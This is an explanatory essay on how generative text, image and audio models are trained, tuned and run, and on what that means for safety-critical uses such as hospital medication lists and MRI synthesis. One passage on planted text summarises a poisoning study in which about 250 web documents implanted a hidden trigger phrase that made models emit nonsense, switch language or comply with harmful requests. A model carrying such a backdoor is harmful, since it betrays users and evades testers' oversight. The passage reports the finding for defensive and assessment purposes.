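# How generative AI systems are trained, tuned and run, and what this means for safety-critical work

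## What generative models are and how the three phases fit together

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new content, such as text, images, audio, video or computer code, in response to a request. Its core is a generative model, a mathematical model that learns a probability distribution over content from a large collection of examples and produces new content by drawing from that distribution. Chat assistants, image generators, and tools that write up medical consultations or complete a programmer's code all contain a generative model.

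The usual starting point, described in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), is a finite set of real examples, assumed to come from an unknown distribution, p_data. Nobody can write that distribution down, so a developer chooses a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different distribution, and training searches for a setting whose distribution is close to p_data. The learned distribution then stands in for the unknown one. *Generative Models* (2026) calls it a "reliable surrogate", but it is reliable, at best, about what the examples tend to look like.

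For text, the units are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A vocabulary holds roughly 10,000 to 100,000 of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, and the number of parameters runs from about a billion to a trillion. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these steps:

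P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". One might ask why anyone needs a network for this, when the frequencies in the collected text are already known. The trouble is the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of twenty tokens. GPT-4, a model that the company OpenAI released in 2023, learned from about 13 trillion tokens (roughly 10¹³), on an estimate cited by Shapiro and Alspector (2024), in *A Grounded Introduction to Large Language Model and Generative AI Technology*. A table of observed frequencies would therefore give probability zero to almost anything new. A network avoids this because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so that a pattern from one context carries over to others it has never met. This is how a model can write a plausible note about a patient who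 appears nowhere in its data. It is also how the note can be plausible and wrong.

Users usually want content that fits a particular request, so they supply a prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives before it generates, such as instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. The target is then the distribution of content given the prompt y, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) writes as p_data(· | y). Sampling means drawing from the model's approximation of that distribution, one token at a time for text.

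### A medication list

Consider a hospital that uses a generative tool to draft medication lists from its records. The hospital and its numbers are invented. The prompt contains an instruction and one patient's record, in which the dose of a certain medicine is 5 mg. The tool has already written the name of the medicine and now needs the number. For the next token, the model gives "5" a probability of 0.80, "10" a probability of 0.15 and "50" a probability of 0.05. (A real model would leave a sliver of probability on every other token in the vocabulary, which the example sets to zero.)

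If the tool samples from these probabilities, about four drafts in five will have the right dose here, and about one in twenty will have ten times the right dose. The three possible lists have the same layout and tone. Nothing in the finished draft shows a pharmacist that "50" was the least likely of the three.

The model gives "50" some probability even though the record is in the prompt, because its probabilities reflect how people write. According to Aboulalaâ, training tries to match the relative frequency of passages in the language, so high probability "means typical, not correct", and nothing in the training objective refers to the world. The record pushes the probabilities towards "5", often strongly, but it acts as one more piece of context alongside every pattern that training extracted from other texts about doses. In this example, the typical dose is also the correct one. For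 a patient whose correct dose is unusual, the same patterns could shift probability away from that dose.

A classifier would handle the same dose differently. It learns only the probability of a label given an input, which *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) contrasts with learning the distribution of the data itself. Dakan and Feller (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI*, use the standard example of a filter that sorts email into spam and not spam, whereas a generative system can write the email. A classifier that chose among the labels 5, 10 and 50 and returned the most probable one would return 5 every time. Its mistakes would also be easy to count, since a tester can list every possible answer in advance. A tester can't do that for a drafted medication list, which may contain a wrong dose, omit a medicine, add one that nobody prescribed, or give the right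 dose at the wrong interval.

A generative model can also do a classifier's job, so the boundary between the two is less sharp than it first appears. Shapiro and Alspector describe a prompt that asks GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to classify a lukewarm sentence about a vacation as neutral, negative or positive. The model outputs "Neutral", but only because that word is the likely continuation of the prompt. For a safety assessor, then, how a model is used matters at least as much as its type.

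Ordinary software differs from both because a programmer specifies its behaviour in advance. A conventional program for the hospital would contain an instruction to read the dose field and print its contents, and a reviewer could find that instruction and trace the printed 5 back to the field. Deep learning, the family of methods behind generative models, replaces hand-written instructions with patterns learned from data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. No line among the parameters means "copy the dose from the record", so an assessor has to test whether the tool usually does this.

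Conventional programs also fail, for instance when the field holds the wrong number or the programmer has read the wrong field. But such a mistake usually has a location in the code, and the same input usually reproduces it. Shapiro and Alspector make the stronger claim that generative models' outputs have properties such as truthfulness and logical consistency "only incidentally", because no mechanism inside the model enforces them. That is a fair description of the model alone, but an engineer can still place ordinary code around it, such as a check that rejects any draft whose doses differ from those in the record.

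### Training, tuning, and the cycle of generation and retuning

IBM's *What is generative AI?* divides the making and running of generative AI systems into three phases: training; tuning; and generation, evaluation and retuning.

Training uses very large amounts of raw data, mostly without labels, and a great deal of computing power. The network works through millions of fill-in-the-blank exercises (billions or trillions in the largest models), predicting a missing or next element and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. The result is a foundation model. The *foundation model* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reserves the term for models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to many later tasks. Few organisations can afford this phase. IBM says it takes thousands of graphics processors, weeks of work and millions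 of dollars, which now looks low for the leading models. Shapiro and Alspector cite an estimate of about $63 million for GPT-4, with 25,000 processors running for 90 to 100 days, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions. Most users therefore pay for access to a foundation model that somebody else has trained, or download its parameters if the developer has published them.

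Tuning adapts the foundation model to a particular use, with a much smaller and more carefully prepared set of data than was used in training. For a customer-service assistant, IBM's example, a team might write hundreds or thousands of documents with typical questions and correct answers. NIST has an entry for the narrower term *fine-tuning*, which means this kind of further training on task-specific data. People may also score alternative outputs for the same prompt, and developers then use the scores to adjust the parameters further. Tuning takes more labour and less computing than training, and developers often outsource the labelling. It can also happen more than once. The laboratory that trained the model usually tunes it to follow instructions, and the firm that sells the medication tool might tune it again on hospital records paired with lists written by pharmacists.

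In the last phase, a user supplies a prompt and the model generates an output while its parameters stay fixed. Shapiro and Alspector distinguish the learning system, which sets the parameters, from the performance system, which the customer receives and which normally runs with learning switched off. When a pharmacist corrects a dose in an on-screen list, therefore, only that list changes. The model will treat the next record as it did before unless somebody collects the corrections and uses them.

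In the rest of this phase, developers and users evaluate the outputs, and the developer retunes the model or changes what surrounds it. One such change is to add retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before generation. This alters the outputs without altering any parameter. The cycle then repeats with the new version. IBM says that a developer may retune an application as often as once a week, while the foundation model changes perhaps every 12 to 18 months. At that fastest rate, an application could go through about 50 to 80 versions on a single foundation model. A hospital that approved the medication tool in January would therefore have good reason to check which version it is running in June.

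IBM's three phases are one of several ways to divide the process. Researchers often count two stages of training, pre-training and post-training, which correspond to IBM's training and tuning, and treat generation separately as "inference". The *International AI Safety Report* uses those terms in a longer list of six stages, which begins with data collection and adds system integration, deployment and monitoring. Dakan and Feller also count three steps, but their third is deployment. These schemes are compatible, but their different terms can cause confusion in a contract or a safety document, where "after training" might mean before or after the tuning that taught the model to follow instructions.

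The longer list is also useful because it separates the model from the system. The report's example is GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A hospital buys a system, and two systems built on the same foundation model may differ in their tuning, the documents they retrieve and the checks they apply, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. The report notes that outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, so the hospital, though closest to the patient, often has the least information about the first two phases.

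### How generated content reaches safety-critical work

Safety-critical work is work in which an error can kill or injure someone. Generated content enters this work in three main ways. In each, the most important factor is who or what could stop a faulty output from hurting someone.

It may enter as a record, such as a medication list, or as advice, such as a suggested diagnosis or an answer about a drug interaction. A clinician or patient reads the content and acts on it, sometimes within minutes, so protection depends on that reader noticing the error. The *International AI Safety Report* found that in specific simulated settings AI systems can be more accurate than physicians at diagnosis, but lack the reliability and consistency needed for real clinical deployment. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and newer models may do better, but the finding does show that a system can be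 accurate on average and still be unfit for clinical use.

Generated content may also enter safety-critical work as an engineering document. An engineer might ask a model to draft a hazard analysis, which sets out the ways a machine could cause harm, or part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Harm comes later and elsewhere, if the draft omits a hazard and the design then fails to address it. Reviewers have more time than they would on a hospital ward, but they have to notice what the draft leaves out.

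Generated code may end up controlling an infusion pump or a set of brakes. The engineer has tools that the pharmacist lacks, since compilers and automated tests can reject much faulty code before it runs. Once the code is in service, though, it acts without anyone reading it. The same difficulty arises with agents, which are systems that carry out a model's outputs as actions over several steps. The *International AI Safety Report* treats agents as a heightened risk because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm.

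The properties that matter in all three settings have different origins. Shapiro and Alspector sort the weaknesses of generative systems by cause, attributing some to statistical prediction itself, some to the training data and some to learning from examples in general. The error rates they report come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries and are weak evidence about current models, but the sorting doesn't depend on those rates. The table below divides the properties in a similar way, by phase. It includes hallucination, which is plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source. Hallucination originates in training but becomes a hazard only when somebody receives the output.

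| Phase | Safety-relevant properties that arise there | In the medication tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Probabilities follow what is typical rather than what is true; the model inherits gaps, outdated facts and biases from its data; it handles unfamiliar cases poorly | "50" has probability 0.05 although the dose in the record is 5 |
| Tuning | Outputs reflect the examples and the preferences of the people who scored them | A tidy, complete-looking list appears whether or not the dose is right |
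| Generation, evaluation and retuning | Outputs vary between runs and depend on the prompt; hallucinations reach a reader; retuning changes behaviour | One draft has 5 and the next has 50; January's test results describe January's version |

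## Training text and code models on large datasets

To train a foundation model for text, developers first collect documents, mostly from the public web, and then discard most of them. Companies rarely describe this work in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models along with the finished parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents two of these models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both are small compared with the leading commercial models, but the paper gives figures for each step.

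### Collecting and filtering text

The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, none later than 31 December 2024. Simple rules removed spam, adult content, very short pages, pages with too many symbols and non-English pages, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Deleting duplicates and near-duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original documents.

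A small classifier then scored each remaining page for quality. The team trained it using answered questions and chats with AI assistants as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web text as examples of bad. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a page resembles a clear answer to a question. A well-written page that recommends a withdrawn drug would probably score well.

The team also added academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from code. The team removed PDFs that linked medical or other sensitive details to a particular person, unless documents of that type are normally public. This protects patients, but it also means the remaining PDFs should include hardly any discharge letters or medication charts, which a hospital tool has to handle.

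### Splitting text into tokens

Before training starts, the developer settles on a tokeniser, a separate program that splits text into tokens. Developers often build one by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Vocabularies have grown beyond the 100,000 entries mentioned earlier. Reflection's Beam model has 151,936, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

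Under this scheme, common words get their own token, while the name of a rare medicine breaks into fragments, some of which may also occur in the names of other medicines. Numbers are a particular concern. "5" and "50" are usually separate entries in the vocabulary, with nothing to indicate that one is ten times the other. "0.5" usually takes three tokens, so a tenfold error can depend on whether the model outputs the decimal point. A model can learn how doses relate to each other, but only from how people use them in text.

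### Predicting the next token

The network that predicts the next token is nearly always a transformer. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Shapiro and Alspector explain that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. A calculation called attention then adjusts each vector according to the tokens around it.

Suppose the medication tool has just written the name of the medicine in its draft and the dose comes next. The transformer compares the current vector with those of the earlier tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The "5" beside the same medicine in the patient's record might get a weight of, say, 0.6, and hundreds of other tokens would share the remaining 0.4. The transformer mixes information from all these tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current vector. It makes several such comparisons in parallel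 and repeats the process through dozens of layers (52 in Beam). It then uses the last vector to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

Comparing every token with every earlier one takes a lot of computation in a long document, so developers restrict it. In Olmo 3, three out of four layers reach back only 4,096 tokens. In Beam, five out of six reach back only 512. The other layers still cover the whole context, so a dose at the top of a long record can influence the output, but fewer layers have direct access to it than to a dose on the last page. An assessor should therefore include long records in any test.

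### Measuring the loss and adjusting the parameters

During training, the text itself supplies the right answer, since the next token is already there. The loss for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln P(actual next token | earlier tokens)

Suppose the medication list were a training document and the model assigned the same probabilities as before: 0.80 for "5", 0.15 for "10" and 0.05 for "50". If the document continues with "5", the loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. If it continues with "50", the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of these values over many tokens.

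For each parameter, the training software calculates how a small change would affect the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This pushes the raw scores, which the model converts into probabilities, up or down. The push on the score of the token that occurred is 1 minus its predicted probability, and the push on every other score is the negative of that token's predicted probability. Suppose the model predicted "5" with probability 0.80, "10" with 0.15 and "50" with 0.05. If the document has "5", the pushes are +0.20 for "5", −0.15 for "10" and −0.05 for "50". If it has "50", they are −0.80, −0.15 and +0.95. A surprising token therefore changes the model much more than an expected one. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, each update averaged over about 8 million tokens, and the main training run took more than 600,000 updates.

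The calculation compares the prediction with the document, and the document may be wrong. If somebody once typed 50 for a patient who took 5 mg, the loss is still 3.00 and the update still makes "50" more probable. Ignoring the occasional wrong figure would also raise the model's average loss. If 80 of 100 similar passages have "5", 15 have "10" and 5 have "50", a model whose probabilities match these shares has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives "5" a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each has an average loss of 0.94, because its loss on the 20 exceptions is so high. The average loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data, including the frequency of mistakes.

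### Choosing the mix, the repetition and the size

Ettinger and colleagues chose their data mix by experiment. They trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on different proportions of the data, and fitted equations that predict benchmark results from those proportions. The optimised web mix contained much more science and software than the web does. In models of 1 billion parameters, it improved the average result but worsened results on 13 of the 54 tasks. For a safety assessor, the weakness of this method is that a field can influence the mix only if the benchmarks cover it.

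Gains in one field can also come with losses in another. Before tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averages 39.7 on the team's code benchmarks, up from 20.5 for its predecessor, Olmo 2, and 61.9 in mathematics, up from 53.9. But it scores 53.8 on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, down from 62.2. The data mix is only one possible cause, since other things also changed between the versions. Still, a hospital that upgraded based on the headline results would have got a base model that did worse on medical questions.

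Good text is scarce, so developers train on it more than once. Earlier research had found that more than a handful of repeats adds little, and the Olmo team set a limit of about seven after its own experiments. The team's final mix included 409 billion tokens of GitHub code, made by repeating 137 billion tokens for about three passes on average. In Beam, repetition turned 13.7 trillion distinct tokens into 23.8 trillion training tokens, and code again had more repeats than ordinary web text (2.32 passes, against 1.51 for English pages).

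A developer must also divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. The usual approximation is that training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, that gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The approximation seems fairly good when checked against Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. For the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, while the more detailed count in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10²⁴.

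An influential rule from 2022, known as "Chinchilla-optimal", recommends about 20 tokens per parameter for the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. Under that rule, Olmo's compute would have trained a model of about 94 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens. Olmo's team instead used over 170 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more data needs less compute for every output. Beam avoids part of the trade-off between model size and running compute with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only about 23 billion of the model's 501 billion parameters for any one token.

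The whole development run for the larger Olmo took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and this phase took roughly 47 of them. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research that led up to it.

Some of the data is synthetic, meaning a program, usually another generative model, wrote it. The Olmo team kept such material out of the main run and introduced it in a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, often called midtraining, which concentrates on mathematics, code and answering questions. Synthetic sources supply at least 48 billion of those tokens. With synthetic data, a developer can produce thousands of worked problems where the web has few. However, a model trained on another model's output can also learn its mistakes, which are presented in tidy, confident text.

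### What is different about code

The code in training data comes mostly from public repositories, the shared folders in which programmers keep a project and its history. Code's share of the training data varies widely, from 7% of Olmo 3's main mix to 35% of Beam's. The Olmo team used a collection that favours educational code and raised the share of Python at the expense of Java. Neither choice targets the software inside an infusion pump, and since manufacturers seldom publish such software, public repositories probably contain little of it. An engineer may therefore find that a model is good at general programming but unreliable on a particular microcontroller or a restrictive safety coding standard.

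Programmers often add lines to the middle of a file, where ordinary next-token prediction uses only the code above the cursor. Developers therefore split training files into a beginning, a middle and an end, and put the middle last. The model then learns P(middle | beginning, end) with the same next-token loss. Olmo's midtraining includes 10 billion tokens of code for this purpose. If a function opens by reading a requested flow rate and ends by sending a safe rate to the motor, a model with this training can use both parts to propose the missing limit check.

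Code also has an advantage over prose because a computer can run it. A developer who generates millions of synthetic programs can discard those that fail to compile or give the wrong answer on test inputs, without human review. Reflection describes Beam's midtraining data as "verifiable" and "correctness-anchored". A medication summary has no equivalent test, so a clinician would have to check it against the record.

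This advantage has limits. Developers do not run the billions of repository files in the main training data, so a file with a dangerous bug has the same kind of influence on the parameters as a correct one. Tests also detect only the errors their writers thought of. If the person who wrote the tests for a pump's software confused millilitres with milligrams, code with the same error would pass.

### What this phase fixes for later users

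Users of a trained model inherit the contents and gaps of its training data. Tuning changes the model again, but with far less data. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the main training run and 45 billion for tuning, less than 1% as many. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, cite experiments in which some effects of the training data's age and filtering persisted after fine-tuning.

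The best-known limit that a model takes from its training data is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the data contains nothing. Developers usually state a single date, but the data sources can end years apart. Olmo 3's web pages and academic PDFs run to December 2024, but its encyclopedia articles end in March 2023 and its scientific preprints in April 2023. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for the model of that name, gives the cutoff as March 2026, the date of the model's latest data. Even a correct date overstates how well the training data covers recent changes, because a guideline published in the final month will appear on few pages, while the one it replaced appears on thousands. A safety case drafted with a model might therefore cite a superseded edition of a standard as current, with the right title and clause numbers for that edition.

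Coverage of specialist fields is uneven, partly because of the filters. When the Beam team applied a standard set of filtering rules to the technical web text it had kept, the rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of three areas: science and engineering, code, and mathematics. The Olmo team dropped PDFs in which tables made up more than 30% of the document or numbers more than 20%. This is a reasonable way to remove junk, but it can also remove documents full of dosing tables or component failure rates.

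Models also have difficulty with rare facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has to learn arbitrary facts one at a time, because no pattern connects them. The maximum dose of an unusual medicine is such a fact. A user would get good answers about common drugs and then poor ones, in the same tone, about the rare drugs for which they most wanted help.

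A model learns errors and outdated practice in proportion to how often people wrote them down, as the loss calculation shows. Several models can also learn the same errors. About 70% of the data for Motif 3 comes from one public collection released by the chip company NVIDIA, which any other developer can use. A team that uses a second vendor's model to check the first one's hazard analysis may therefore get a less independent check than it expects, because both models could have learned the same omission from the same pages.

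### Memorised text and planted text

A model can also reproduce passages from its training data word for word. Sometimes that is what the user wants. Shapiro and Alspector point out that "four score and seven" rarely occurs outside Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, so "years ago" naturally comes next. The same mechanism can reproduce someone's address, which could breach their privacy, or a function from a licensed program, which a company may have no right to ship. Memorisation also distorts evaluation, since a model trained on an examination paper and its answers will get a mark that overstates its ability.

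Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but deliberately repeating good text counteracts this. Some developers also change the training itself. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that training for the first Apertus models suppressed verbatim memorisation, and that the team removed personal data and applied website owners' refusals retroactively to older copies of their pages. The method for suppressing memorisation, called Goldfish, leaves some tokens out of the loss, so that training never pushes the model to reproduce a complete passage. In tests with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the Goldfish versions did about as well on benchmarks as standard ones, and the largest did better on nearly all of them. The method seems to do little harm to performance, though benchmark scores do not measure how much text someone could still extract.

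Anyone can publish on the web, so someone could plant documents there to influence a future model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this risk on 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, while 100 were not. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models safer.

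The faults the researchers planted in this phase were fairly mild. When a certain phrase appeared, the model produced nonsense in one experiment and changed language in another, but it otherwise behaved normally. Further training on clean text weakened the language fault. The researchers also planted examples in tuning data, which caused a more serious fault. When the phrase appeared, the model complied with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. It is uncertain whether about 250 documents in the main training data would be enough to affect far larger models or to cause faults that serious. But ordinary testing would be unlikely to find such a fault, because testers would have no reason to include the phrase. To a user, it would look like a sudden failure on one input after months of normal service.

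### What a buyer can ask for

Some developers already publish what a buyer needs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tabulates the size of each source, the number of passes through it and its share of the total, and lists sources the team considered and left out. The requests below are realistic in that sense. The last column is for a buyer whose developer declines to answer.

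| Inherited property | What to ask the developer for | What a buyer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | The latest date for each source, and the dates of any later training | Ask about dated changes in the field and see where the answers stop being current |
| Uneven coverage | Token counts by subject, human language and programming language, with the filtering rules | Compare results on common and rare cases from the buyer's own work |
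| Errors and outdated practice | Named sources, the definition of "quality", and which models wrote the synthetic text | Test questions on which practice has changed or a mistake is widespread |
| Memorisation | Results of attempts to extract training text, and overlap with public tests | Test on unpublished cases and search for matches to generated code |
| Planted data | Controls on who could alter each source, and how the developer screened it | Limit what a faulty output can do, since testing is unlikely to reveal the fault |

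Most buyers will get only part of this. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements and found that the average release met about nine. All 41 had published parameters, so the sample leaves out the closed commercial models that many hospitals and manufacturers use. Among the 27 releases that offered parameters but little else, 23 gave the size of the training data and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject. None of the 41 releases fully documented the overlap between its training data and its tests. When a release failed a requirement, its documents were insufficient, but the developer may still have done the work.

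Disclosure also changes between versions. In 24 comparisons of successive releases, Islam and Zaman counted 38 items that the later documentation no longer covered adequately and 28 that it newly covered. For example, Meta published a list of named sources and their proportions for its first Llama model but not for Llama 3.1. A buyer who has good answers about one version should ask the same questions again before moving to the next.

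## Training and running image and audio models

Unlike text models, most image generators are diffusion models, which start with a full frame of random noise and improve the whole frame over many steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes this process as coarse to fine, with the broad layout appearing before the detail. During training, software adds noise to real images, and a network learns to identify the noise.

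### Adding noise and learning to predict it

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They rescaled each pixel's brightness to run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). For each pixel of a real image x₀, the training software draws a random number e from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · e

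Here t is the noise level, and a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels. At the last level, a is about 0.00004, so the image contributes less than 1% of its original brightness.

The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and outputs an estimate ê of the noise e in each pixel. The loss is the average of (e − ê)². Nobody has to label anything, because the software generated the noise and so already has the correct values. The software repeats this with new images, noise levels and random numbers, adjusting the parameters each time as in text training.

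Take a bright pixel with x₀ = 0.8, and let a = 0.25 and e = −0.4. Then xₜ = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.054, which is mid-grey. Turning the formula round gives the original brightness from an estimate of the noise:

x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · ê) / √a

The correct noise estimate, −0.4, gives a brightness of 0.8. An estimate of −0.5 gives 0.97, so an error of 0.1 in the noise causes an error of 0.17 in the brightness. The same mistake would shift the pixel by about 1.0, half the range from black to white, at a = 0.01, but by only 0.01 at a = 0.99. Guesses made from a very noisy image are therefore unreliable, which is one reason to remove the noise in small steps.

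### Removing the noise

To generate an image, the software fills the frame with random numbers and works down through the noise levels. At each level the network predicts the noise, and the software removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (1 − b) / √(1 − a) · ê) / √b + s · z

In this formula, b is the equivalent of a for a single step, z is a new random number and s sets its size. The pixel above is at about level 368 of Ho and colleagues' 1,000, where b is roughly 0.993 and s roughly 0.086. With ê = −0.5, the prediction moves the pixel from 0.054 to 0.058, and the new noise then typically shifts it by about 0.09 in either direction. The noise has far more effect than the prediction in any one step. The predictions outweigh the noise only because their effect is consistent over hundreds of steps.

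Squared error also trains the network to predict an average when several originals could lie behind a noisy image, because the average has the lowest loss. Suppose a patch of a scan is noisy, and 30% of similar training images show a lesion of brightness 0.8 there while the other 70% show healthy tissue of brightness 0.2. The average is 0.38, which matches neither, so a model that output this prediction directly would produce a grey blur. When a model generates the image in steps, the random noise pushes the patch towards one possibility and later steps sharpen it. A well-trained model would therefore show a crisp lesion in about three runs out of ten. As with the drafted dose in the medication list, the finished image doesn't show how likely the alternative was.

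### Flow matching

Many newer systems use flow matching, which *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) classes as a type of diffusion. It draws a straight line between noise and image. Time t now runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image):

xₜ = (1 − t) · e + t · x

The network learns to predict the velocity, x − e, again with a squared-error loss. To generate an output, the software draws a random starting point, which is the only random step, and then repeatedly adds the predicted velocity times the step length. If the pixel starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8, the velocity is 1.2, and four steps of 0.25 take it through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8.

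Real paths are seldom this straight. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains that the best predictor averages the velocities of all the images compatible with the current noisy one. At pure noise, every training image is compatible, so a perfectly trained model that took a single step from noise to image would return the average of its whole training set. With more steps, the average covers fewer images as the picture takes shape. To speed up generation, developers can use numerical methods that follow a curved path in fewer steps, or train a second model to imitate the slow process in a few steps or even one.

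### Compression and text prompts

An image of 512 × 512 pixels has 262,144 positions, and processing all of them at every step takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore usually train an encoder that compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent space, and a decoder that turns the grid back into an image. The diffusion or flow process runs in the latent space. The encoder in the widely used Stable Diffusion models divides each side by 8, which leaves 4,096 positions with a few numbers at each.

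This compression can discard important detail, which the decoder can then only estimate. Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, built a model that predicts how an ordinary breast MRI scan would look after an injection of contrast agent, the fluid that makes tumours stand out. They found that downsampling by a factor of 8 discarded the fine blood vessels and tissue texture that radiologists need, so they trained their own encoder to downsample by a factor of 4.

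A text prompt enters the process as a set of vectors that the network uses at each step. In training, the software leaves the prompt out of some examples, so the same network learns to predict noise with and without it. Guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ê = ê(no prompt) + w · (ê(prompt) − ê(no prompt))

The number w is the guidance strength. Suppose that for the same grey pixel the network predicts −0.3 without the prompt and −0.4 with it. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect and the pixel reconstructs to 0.63. At w = 1 the model follows the prompt as trained and the pixel reconstructs to 0.80. The value rises to 0.97 at w = 2 and 1.15 at w = 3, which is brighter than white, so the software has to reduce it to the maximum. (Some programs use 0 for the case that is 1 here.) In flow matching, the same formula applies to velocities.

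### What the seed, the steps and the guidance strength change

The seed is the number the software uses to generate all its random draws. The same prompt gives a different image with a different seed. Joshi and colleagues ran an earlier diffusion model, CCNet, with four different sets of random noise for the same patient and the same moment after injection. The overall shape of the breast stayed the same, but the extent of the tumour changed. A hospital could fix the seed so that everyone sees the same tumour, but that would hide the variation without making the tumour's size more accurate.

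The number of steps determines how closely the software follows the path the network has learned. Too few steps leave blur or distorted shapes. Beyond a certain number, extra steps mostly add computing time, and they cannot add information about the patient.

Raising the guidance strength makes a model's outputs match the prompt more closely but vary less. If a user asks for a chest X-ray with pneumonia, a high setting will tend to produce textbook cases with strong contrast. Someone who tested a diagnostic tool on these images would overestimate the tool's accuracy, because few of the images would show subtle cases.

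### Sound as tokens

A digital recording is a long series of pressure measurements, often 24,000 a second, which is too many to predict efficiently one by one. A neural codec shortens the series. Its encoder turns each slice of sound, lasting perhaps 1/75 of a second, into a vector. The codec finds the closest match in a learned list of, say, 1,024 vectors and keeps only the match's position in the list, which becomes a token. It uses a second list to encode the difference between the vector and its match, a third to encode what remains after that, and so on. With eight lists, a second of sound becomes 600 tokens. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound.

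To generate speech, a transformer takes the text, and often a sample of the desired voice, and predicts audio tokens much as a text model predicts words. The codec's decoder then converts the tokens into sound. Sampling can change the rhythm or stress between runs, and sometimes the model skips or repeats a word. If a system reads out doses, testers have to check the audio itself, because the speech can be wrong even when the text is correct, and "fifteen" and "fifty" differ by only a fraction of a second of sound.

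Speech recognition runs in the opposite direction. In many current systems an encoder processes the audio and a generative decoder writes the transcript, with a probability for each word of

P(next word | audio, words so far)

When speech is clear, the audio largely determines which words a speech recogniser's decoder writes. During a pause or under the noise of a fan, the audio gives very little information, but the words so far still make some continuations likely. If a doctor says "take one tablet" and the patient then coughs, the decoder may write "twice a day" because those words often come next. Older recognisers that match each slice of audio to a speech sound or to silence are less able to do this, though they make other mistakes. Researchers have measured invented passages in real transcripts, and a clinical note-taking tool that uses a decoder like this can copy them into a patient's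 record.

### One network for text, images and sound

Since 2025, several groups have published models that handle both images and audio. *Ming-Omni* (2025), from Ant Group's Inclusion AI, accepts text, images, audio and video. A separate encoder turns each medium into tokens, and a shared mixture-of-experts network processes the tokens, using a different router for each medium. Modules attached to the network then produce speech and images. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025) uses one encoder to map speech, music and background sound into a shared representation.

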